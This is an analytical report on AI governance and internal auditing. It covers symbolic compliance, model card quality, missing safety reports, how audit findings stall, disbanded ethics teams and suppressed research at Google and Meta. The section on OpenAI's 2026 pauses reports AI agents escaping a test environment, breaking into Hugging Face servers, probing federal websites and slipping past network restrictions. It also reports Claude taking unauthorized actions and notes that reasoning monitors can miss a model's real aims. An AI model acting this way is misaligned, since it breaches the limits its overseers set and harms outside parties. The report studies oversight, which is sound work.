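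Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to laws against discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but left unclear how employers should comply. Many wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaints procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman called these symbolic structures, because they show a commitment to the law. Some of these structures reduced discrimination and others were merely symbolic, but they looked alike from outside.

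Edelman and her colleagues then examined about a thousand federal decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the structures worked. Employers had in effect helped define what the law required of them. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it accepted a completed impact assessment as proof that a company had reduced the harm.

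Power's account doesn't depend on a law, so it applies equally to a company that audits itself to reassure its board. Edelman's is more useful for predicting what happens when a company gets to interpret vague rules. Neither account shows that documentation is useless, since people hired for appearances may take the job seriously, and a policy written for show can help an employee who quotes it in a complaint.

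There is some evidence of symbolic compliance in AI. Deng and colleagues reviewed a few studies of fields with privacy or anti-discrimination laws, including finance, recruitment and healthcare. Companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing to signal commitment but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, which would have given them plenty of numbers for a model card, and tried to justify their model with the measures they picked.

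To tell whether a review affected a product or was only a formality, an auditor or board member needs evidence from outside the document. The simplest evidence is the order of events. If the product team finished the impact assessment after it had settled the design, the assessment can't have influenced the design. Records of changes also help, but they can be ambiguous. A review that never stops or alters a product may be a formality, or the teams may have learned to fix problems before the review.

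For a stronger test, the head of internal audit could give reviewers a convincing impact assessment for a system with a known problem, such as a training set with almost no women, and see whether they object. If they approve it, they are probably checking only that the form is complete. A company could also introduce a new form in half its product teams, chosen at random, and after six months compare how many serious problems independent testers find in each half. This would take more effort, but it would measure whether the form makes products safer.

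### How good the documents are

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), the largest early study of documentation quality, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Auditors most need the last two. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Because anyone can post a model on the site, the results are better evidence about the wider community than about large companies with staff for this work.

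The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, examines large companies that build foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products are built on. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its main model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. They asked the companies for reports on their practices. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not provide one, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

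The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies published least about their training data, computing power, users and effects on the economy. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

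The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall in 2025 comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, raised the standard for several others and included some companies for the first time. The earlier rise also owed much to a change of method, because in 2024 companies could earn points by giving the researchers information they had never published before. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

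Mamirov and colleagues tried to make such assessments faster. For each of 50 models, their software searched the web for documents on topics such as training data and resistance to jailbreaks. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether the information on each topic was detailed, superficial or absent. The whole exercise cost less than $3. The researchers gave safety extra weight, so safety tests and the most serious risks made up 45 per cent of the score.

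The largest gaps were in the safety topics. Each of the 50 models could earn four points for documenting tests of deceptive behaviour, and together they lost 148 of the possible 200. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety. In a separate sample of 100 Hugging Face cards and five frontier models' documents, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A reader comparing two models may have trouble finding the matching sections.

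The two assessments disagree sharply about xAI.

| | Transparency Index | *AI Transparency Atlas* |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | 13 companies | 50 models |
| Evidence | Company reports, or information the researchers gathered | Public documents that software found |
| Who decides | Researchers | Three language models, by majority |
| Emphasis | How companies build models, what the models are like and how people use them | Safety tests and serious risks |
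| xAI's score | 14 out of 100 | About 80 per cent |

Both scores could be fair, because the two assessments emphasize different kinds of disclosure. A company that describes its safety tests in detail but says little about its data and users would do well in the *Atlas* and badly in the Index. The *Atlas* may also give higher scores because a language model can rate a long passage as thorough when it isn't. The *Atlas* is also inconsistent about its framework, describing 23 subsections but listing 36. More importantly, both assessments measure how much a company discloses, so a company could gain points in either one with a detailed account of a badly designed test.

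### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe the promises this appeared to break. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report, including safety tests, on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

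Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. One governance expert called the card's information on safety tests "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. Google published a longer report in late June.

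In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company replied that it was keeping its promises and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). When journalists asked in April whether the institute was involved, the company had not answered.

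Much of the dispute is about what counts as a release. Google had called the March version a preview and planned its full report for the finished model. The lawmakers wanted the company to define deployment as the point when the public can first use a model. Their definition is better for safety, because a preview can do the same harm as a finished product. Google may well have done all the tests it claimed, but for three weeks the public had to take its word for that. A card published after release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day.

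Other companies had similar gaps. Critics said Meta's card for Llama 4 was too short. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch and issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many tests. A company that decides for itself which models are important enough to document can skip a report without breaking its promise, by narrowing its definition of an important model.

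### Longer cards in 2026

By late 2026, timing was less of a problem, at least at Google. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model's general release on 13 October, and Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, gives the same date for the latest version of the model's card, so the card must have been available by release day. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, with separate sections on how the harm could occur, how the company tested for it, what outside testers did and what the company concluded.

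The newer difficulty is length. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words. At 240 words a minute, they would take about 33 hours to read. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or more than two hours each. Companies often ran different tests, or the same test under different conditions, so their models would be hard to compare even after reading every card.

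The amount of detail companies publish about their models also still varies. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with an extensive model card. xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 in April, covering malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities, so whether they are right depends on what counts as extensive. Companies that publish long reports on their largest models may also write much shorter ones for models released in between.

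### Reading one card closely

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model card dated 2 September 2026, covers one of these models. For example, an auditor reading its limitations section would ask of each statement who tested what, which standard they used and what the company decided as a result. The table covers only that section.

| Statement, in brief | Who tested what | Standard | Decision |
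|---|---|---|---|
| The model may hallucinate, like other foundation models | No tester or error rate given | None given | None given |
| The company has recently strengthened its safeguards | No tester or test given | None given | To strengthen them, but not how |
| The model may use more tokens (units of text) at higher effort settings | No tester or amount given | None given | None given |
| The model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some areas and January 2025 in others | No test given, but users can check | Not needed | None given |

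The first statement is true of every large language model, so the reader learns nothing about this one from it. A useful version would give the share of false answers on a named test and the highest share the company would accept. The third and fourth are more informative, because a business can plan for higher costs and a user can avoid relying on the model for recent events.

The second statement, which reads like news, also appears word for word in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* from July and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* from August. The company may have strengthened its safeguards before each release, or someone may have copied the sentence. Readers can't tell which, because none of the three sections describes what changed.

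For further limitations, the card refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, which refers them to the one for 3.6 Flash. That card points to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, which points to the December 2025 card for Gemini 3 Flash. Reusing text is sensible if the models are similar, and it avoids contradictions, but the reader has to assume that limitations the company described nine months and four models earlier still apply. The 3.8 card's passage on acceptable use names Gemini 3.7 Flash as the model in question, probably because the text was copied.

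Google can be more precise when it has a defined standard. A Gemini card archived by ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to company documents, has an entry for "instrumental reasoning", which concerns whether a model could plan in ways that undermine human control. According to the entry, the model did not reach either of two "Critical Capability Levels", which Google DeepMind defines as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The entry gives a standard and a result, but the reader must look elsewhere for the test and infer that the result removed one obstacle to release.

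A recent revision is weak evidence of recent testing. In the same archive, one update changed only a single sentence of the card's 70, which lists Google's other models.

The company could answer all the questions in a few lines on the hiring program's card. In January, the responsible-AI team set a minimum ratio of 0.8 between women's and men's interview rates. In March, it tested version 2.3 on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women and found a ratio of 0.7. The product manager postponed the release until a new version passed the same test. If the company published that entry and then released version 2.3 anyway, a rejected applicant could quote the entry in a complaint.

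## Getting findings acted on when they conflict with company priorities

The product manager who postponed version 2.3 of the hiring program followed the company's rule but missed a launch date. Many audit findings force a manager to choose between following the rules and launching on time. Birhane and colleagues found that AI audits seldom lead to a recall, a redesign or a change in company policy, and do so less consistently than audits in older industries. Most of the studies they examined came from academics, who can't order a company to act. Internal auditors usually can't either, but they can follow a finding through the company and see where work on it stops.

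### The life of a finding

Suppose the manager had wanted to release version 2.3 in April despite its ratio of 0.7. The table shows what a good record of the finding would contain, with a warning sign for each step.

| Step | Entry for the hiring program | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The product manager, who controls the budget for retraining | The owner is a whole department, or someone who has left |
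| Deadline | 15 April, before the planned release | The date has moved more than once |
| Escalation | The chief technology officer hears if the deadline passes, and the board committee a month later | Nobody outside the product team knows about the problem |
| Release gate | The head of responsible AI must approve version 2.3 before any customer gets it | The sales team has already announced the date |
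| Accepted risk | A release at 0.7 needs an executive's signature, which expires after six months | The person who accepted the risk is the one who wanted to launch |
| Closure | The auditors repeat the March test and get a ratio of at least 0.8 | The product team closed the finding itself |

The owner of a finding needs the power to fix the problem. If only the data team can retrain the model, a finding assigned to the product manager will wait until the data team has time. The owner also has to understand the problem. Deng and colleagues report that engineers often lack training in explaining fairness audit results to managers, while policy staff struggle to turn principles into instructions engineers can use. A ratio of 0.7 may mean little to a manager who has never heard of the four-fifths rule. The auditors could add that, if the rate for men stays the same, the program must pick 30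 more of every 1,000 women to meet the company's limit.

The IIA's standards require internal auditors to check that managers have carried out the agreed actions. If managers miss a deadline, the auditors must get an explanation from them, and the chief audit executive then considers whether the delay amounts to accepting the risk. Without such a rule, a finding can stay open for years even though nobody decided to leave the problem unfixed.

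Sometimes a manager decides to leave a problem unfixed, which can be reasonable if a fix would cost far more than the harm it prevents or cause a worse fault elsewhere. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a chief audit executive who thinks management has accepted too much risk must raise it with senior management and then, if necessary, with the board, but auditors are not responsible for resolving the disagreement.

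However, the manager who accepts a risk is seldom harmed by it. If 1,000 women apply each month and the ratio stays at 0.7 for six months, women would get about 180 fewer interviews than they would at the company's own minimum. An executive may hesitate to sign a form that includes this number, but sign without hesitation if it mentions only "residual fairness risk". The expiry date matters because a temporary exception can become permanent once everyone who remembers it has changed jobs.

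A finding should be closed only if the system passes a repeat of the original test. Otherwise the product team could close it by promising a fix in the next version or by persuading someone to lower the limit to 0.7.

### Who can stop a launch

A reviewer's power depends partly on what happens if nobody makes a decision. After an advisory review, the launch goes ahead unless an executive intervenes, whereas a release gate holds the launch until a named person approves it. Because a gate can delay a launch, product teams have a reason to describe a release as a minor update that needs no approval.

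At frontier developers, executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so it can't block a launch by itself. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject those recommendations, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

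Companies have good reasons to let someone overrule the reviewers. A reviewer may be blamed for a harmful launch but rarely for delaying a useful product, and so may be too cautious. An absolute veto would also give product teams a stronger reason to hide problems. A sensible compromise is to let a senior executive overrule a block, but only in writing and with a copy to the board. If executives overrule blocks often, reviewers may stop imposing them, and the company will then have no record of the disagreement.

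### Why findings stall

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025, although companies created many specialist roles in between. The figure is a count of papers, not companies, and much of the evidence comes from people who do this work and naturally want more support for it. Even so, so many separate groups of interviewees are unlikely to all be wrong about this.

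The studies also explain how low priority leaves findings unresolved. Responsible-AI staff often work within schedules and budgets set by product teams, so they have time only for shallow tests. Managers assign engineers to build models first, which leaves few to fix the faults the tests reveal. Leaders push back when a fix would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said colleagues avoided responsible-AI work because other projects had more resources. Startups have even more difficulty, so large technology companies are probably the favourable case.

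Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang, Henriette Cramer and Rumman Chowdhury interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Most commonly, organisations acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press or new regulation. It was often unclear who was accountable for a system's effects, and the measures used to judge products and staff gave people little reason to reduce harm.

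*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila, draws on about 25 interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs", because they had to persuade colleagues to adopt new practices without the authority to require them. It identifies three obstacles: companies organised their work around product launches, rewarded results that were easy to measure, and frequently reorganised their teams.

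All three obstacles could affect the hiring program. The manager's dashboard would show how many vacancies the program filled each week, but not how many qualified women it turned away. If the manager agreed to fix the problem and then moved to another product, the auditors would have to start again with a successor. A company can deal with these two obstacles fairly easily, by adding the interview ratio to the dashboard and assigning each finding to a position instead of a person. The pressure to launch is harder to reduce, because the company earns money from launches.

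Both studies rely mainly on the accounts of people doing ethics work, and neither tracked what happened to a set of findings. They help explain why findings stall, but can't be used to estimate how many do.

People also set concerns aside for reasons other than commercial pressure. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for combating human trafficking, some of them in law enforcement or organisations that support survivors. Many were strongly committed to preventing harm but still narrowed, postponed or dropped some concerns. Their profession and workplace influenced which problems they regarded as ethical. The sample is small and the field unusual, but the same could happen at the hiring company. If engineers there regard the form that blind applicants can't open as an ordinary software bug, they may give it a low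 priority and never tell the auditors.

Practitioners have had more success when they connected a problem to something the company already cared about. Deng and colleagues found that the risk of breaking the law was a powerful argument, especially in companies with established legal departments. In some studies, companies supported work on explaining a model's decisions only after customers asked for it. The hiring program's auditors could point out that employers in New York City need a yearly audit and may choose a competitor's product if this one does badly in it. But this approach doesn't help when a harm threatens neither sales nor the company's legal position. Several studies in the review also warn that arguments based on profit tend to produce superficial changes.

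### The risk to people who object

When a company has no reliable procedure for handling a finding, someone has to keep raising it for it to progress. Ali and colleagues concluded that employees who did this took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. Managers could see them as obstacles to a launch, and a reorganisation could remove the coworkers who supported them.

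A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. Around the end of September 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of violating its policies on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said that talking to METR had been his job.

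Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. The dismissals may still affect other employees, and the three said they feared that the company's statements had discouraged open disagreement. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a legal policy specialist, who says that California law generally protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell a private outside group or the press. An employee with an unresolved finding therefore has much to lose if the company's escalation route doesn't work.

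### Closed and dispersed teams

Findings can also lose their support when the company breaks up the team behind them. Since 2022, several companies have closed or reduced teams working on AI ethics and safety.

| Date | Team or process | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter's machine-learning ethics team | Laid off nearly all of it | Twitter was losing over $4 million a day (its reason for company-wide cuts) |
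| March 2023 | Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Dismissed its last members during wider job cuts | It had added responsible-AI staff elsewhere |
| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI team | Moved most members to its generative AI group | To bring them closer to product development |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Moved the remaining members to other research groups | To integrate safety more deeply into research |
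| May 2025 | Meta's product risk reviews | Planned to automate up to 90 per cent of them, according to NPR | To speed up decisions and keep people for new or complex issues |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | Disbanded it and reassigned the members | Routine reorganisation |

Twitter closed its team outright. The team had carried out the image-cropping audit, and its director was Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors. Elon Musk bought the company in late October and a week later laid off about half of its employees, including almost everyone on this team. The company's losses may explain the size of the cuts, but not why they included nearly the whole team.

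Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer that Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of them to product teams, and in March 2023 it dismissed the remaining members, about seven people. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company rules that the Ethics and Society team had helped designers apply.

Before it closed, the team warned that Microsoft's image generator could harm artists by imitating their work. One of its suggestions was to prevent users from entering the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that the company began releasing the tool without doing this, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true. Agreeing beforehand on a test for closing the finding, such as whether the tool could still copy a named artist's style,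 would have made it easier for the two sides to tell whether the changes were enough.

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023, the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The case is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of its audits, because this was mainly a research team.

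Under Meta's 2025 plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from software instead of a human reviewer. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions. This could give reviewers more time for difficult cases, but the software relies on the product team's answers. A team that has overlooked a risk is unlikely to report it, so its product may never reach a human reviewer.

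There is a serious argument for moving specialists into product teams. A specialist who works beside engineers hears about a design before it is settled and can help fix a problem instead of writing a report about it. A central team may first see the product a few weeks before launch, when changes are hard to make. Deng and colleagues describe specialists who work to other people's schedules. These specialists might also have more influence if they belonged to the team that set the schedule.

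The disadvantage is a loss of independence. The specialist's manager now runs the product and decides on promotions, so under the three lines model the specialist has moved from the second line to the first. The company may also miss patterns across products. If five product teams each find a small gap in their own system, nobody may notice that the gaps have the same cause.

A company could keep some of the benefits of both arrangements by placing specialists in product teams but having a central office set their goals and receive their findings. An outsider could judge whether a dispersal has worked by asking how many of the specialists still did the same work a year later, and whom they could tell if their product manager ignored them. The reasons in the table don't include either piece of information.

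### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Companies sometimes stop valuable work for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. It responded by pausing research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have a critical level of ability in cyberattacks.

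OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. The company's largest planned run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

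The evidence about Astra is the closer of the two to an audit finding, because OpenAI set the standard before the test and the result had consequences. The Preparedness Framework already required adequate safeguards during development for any model that reached its Critical threshold, even if the company did not plan to release it. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model had met the threshold for cybersecurity, the first to do so. The tests would count as an internal audit only if the people who ran them were separate from the people who built Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

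Another incident led to the September pause. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system again. The pause ended on 1 October.

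Public pressure may also have played a part. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. Lawmakers were already urging AI companies to slow down. But the failure of a central assumption in the safety case was a good reason to stop even without that pressure.

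OpenAI cited incidents and capability tests to explain the pauses, not the work of an internal audit team. But an audit might have helped earlier. Before July, the company focused its monitoring on models used by staff and on frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. Auditors could have found the gap by comparing a list of all such jobs with a list of the monitored ones, though this might not have prevented the break-in. In September, they could have tested the safety case's assumption about internet access before the agent's actions disproved it.

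OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a training run. If its monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof for most audit findings, where work continues until someone shows that the problem is serious.

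The monitoring this rule requires takes a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the model activity it covers. The rule also works only if the software detects the breach. The monitors look at a model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real aims.

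OpenAI has added reviews at earlier stages as well. In May, its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied risk assessments to models released to the public, but only in some cases to models used inside the company. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The review before staff use matters because a model with access to the company's own systems can do harm before any customer has used it. An auditor would want to know who can refuse approval at each stage, and whether any model has failed a review.

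OpenAI also wants more documentation. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as something to work towards. Such documents can affect what a company does. In the September incident, the company stopped work when a specific assumption in the document proved false.

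Anthropic had a similar experience. It paused some of its work after incidents during cybersecurity tests, then resumed most of it with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). As in the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, both companies took their most visible action after something had gone wrong.

### Signs that a team has force

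A board member can learn a good deal about an audit team's influence from the company's records of the team's findings. The usual measure is the share of findings closed on time, but it can be misleading because managers can extend the deadlines. Suppose a company reports that it closed 34 of the 40 findings due last year on time, or 85 per cent. If ten of those 34 met only an extended deadline, the company closed just 24 by the original date, or 60 per cent.

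The total may also hide the most important cases. If eight of the 40 findings were serious, and five of those were among the six that the company failed to close, then it dealt with only three of its eight serious problems on time. The company should also report separately the findings that managers closed by accepting the risk, because those faults remain in the system.

Delayed launches are better evidence of a team's power, but a team that can hold back a minor feature for a week may have no influence over the company's main product. The board member could choose the year's five most valuable launches and ask what serious problems the reviewers found in each and whether the release date moved. If the reviewers withdrew their objections shortly before a planned release, the auditors should be able to point to a new test result that justified the withdrawal.

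The list of accepted risks shows what happened when the reviewers lost an argument. If product managers have accepted most of the serious risks in their own products, the escalation process probably isn't working. It is a better sign if senior executives accepted those risks, gave reasons and set expiry dates. An empty list at a large company should cause concern, because managers are more likely to accept risks informally than to never release a product with a known fault. In the hiring program's case, the list should show who allowed version 2.3 to go out with a ratio of 0.7, when that permission expired and whether anyone renewed it.

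## What gets published and what is held back

The public could learn a good deal about a company from a list of the risks it has accepted. But companies normally keep these lists internal, as they do audit findings, unless an employee proposes publication and several departments agree. Employees who expect a refusal may never ask, so some material is held back without review.

### How a result leaves the company

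A result usually passes through three reviews. In research review, senior colleagues check the method and look for trade secrets. In legal review, lawyers consider whether the text reveals personal data, breaks a contract or could help someone sue the company. In communications review, press staff consider how journalists and customers will read it.

Suppose the hiring program's auditors want to publish their March test. They write that version 2.3 fell below the company's limit because it picked women at 0.7 times the rate for men. The research reviewer asks for a margin of error. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the data are consistent with a ratio from about 0.60 to 0.82. The lawyer notices that 0.82 is above the limit and asks the auditors to write that the program "may fall short of an internal target". The press officer moves that sentence to an appendix and opens the report with the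 program's high ratings from recruiters.

The research reviewer made the report more accurate, and the other two reviewers added nothing false. But few readers of the final version would learn that the program had failed its test. Finding this out requires comparing the published text with the first draft, which only someone inside the company could do. The auditors should therefore keep every draft and record who asked for each change.

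### Reasons for secrecy

Some results should stay private, at least for a while. If only two blind people applied, publishing the hiring program's errors for blind applicants could identify them. Describing hidden text that still takes control of the program would help anyone who wanted to cheat. If a new method for training the model were published, competitors could copy it.

Each of these reasons justifies withholding only part of a result, or withholding it only for a time. Privacy justifies leaving out results for small groups, but not the overall ratio of 0.7. Security justifies delaying publication until the engineers have fixed the weakness. Trade secrecy may justify withholding how a model works, but it's a poor reason to hide its error rate.

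The fear of lawsuits is harder to limit because it grows with the seriousness of the finding. It is also realistic. According to the privacy group EPIC, American states that sued Meta over harm to teenagers relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, obtained through the courts. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay most of the states up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The states would have had less evidence if Meta had never studied its users. Birhane and colleagues describe internal auditors as typically trying to minimise the company's liability, and one way to do that is to avoid creating evidence.

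A company can also use attorney-client privilege, which lets it keep confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, out of court. The company's lawyers might ask for an audit of the hiring program so they can advise on discrimination law. The auditors then report to the lawyers, who show the results to as few people as possible. This can serve the public, since managers who can speak frankly to a lawyer may discover they are breaking the law and stop. But the engineers who could fix the program may never see the report. Privilege covers the communication but not the facts in it, so a rejected applicant could still ask a court for the interview rates.

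### Google's "sensitive topics"

In 2020, Google added a review for research on sensitive topics. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes internal web pages with instructions for researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. Reuters found that the sensitive topics also included bias in Google's own services, which is the main subject of a fairness auditor's work.

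Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had asked researchers in at least three cases not to present its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told the researchers behind a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. Google declined to comment. The evidence is fairly good, because the reporters had internal messages as well as interviews, but three papers don't show how often this happened. The requirement to consult before starting a study may have had a larger effect than the edits, but that effect is harder to detect because studies that were never started leave no drafts or results to examine.

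The report appeared three weeks after Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* links her departure to disagreements over her work. Gebru and several co-authors, some of them at universities, had written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they learn from text on the web. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google ended her employment immediately, saying it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

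Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before their deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. Colleagues disputed the first complaint, saying that Google often approved papers at short notice. If they were right, managers could choose which late papers to stop, and could use the two-week rule to block unwelcome results. Reviewers often make the second complaint, and authors usually answer it by adding references. The paper came out in March 2021 anyway, because Google could not withdraw it on behalf of the outside authors.

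Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, within three months of Gebru's departure. They had been the two people best placed to object to the new review. Mitchell had used software to search her work messages for evidence that the company had mistreated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company, which would be a serious breach for any employee. Outsiders can't tell whether Google would have dismissed someone else for the same conduct. Google also promised to change how it reviewed research and handled the departure of senior staff.

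### Facebook's research on teenagers

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to regulators, Congress and The Wall Street Journal in 2021. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook, renamed Meta that October, published two sets of slides with its own comments. It pointed out that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

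These corrections matter because readers of the slide alone would have overestimated the harm, but Facebook offered them only after the leak. If it had published the study when its researchers finished it, it could have explained the figure first. The research studied users and did not audit a particular AI system, though the teenagers were describing, in part, the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

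The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week without it, people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Lawyers for American school districts alleged that Meta then cancelled further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

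Meta's objection is plausible. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and say that they do. But Meta could have looked for the same effect with a measure that depends less on expectations, or published the result with a warning. The account of events inside the company comes from its opponents in court, who chose which documents to quote. Those documents were not public when the allegations appeared.

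### Lawyers in Meta's research

Six current and former Meta researchers went to Congress in September 2025 with allegations that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research after Haugen's disclosures, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). One of them, Jason Sattizahn, had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality headsets. In the *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he told senators that he had to show lawyers his plans, data and reports at every stage. He said the company removed questions about psychological harm from his surveys because it was "too risky" to know the answers, and told him to describe harms as industry-wide problems.

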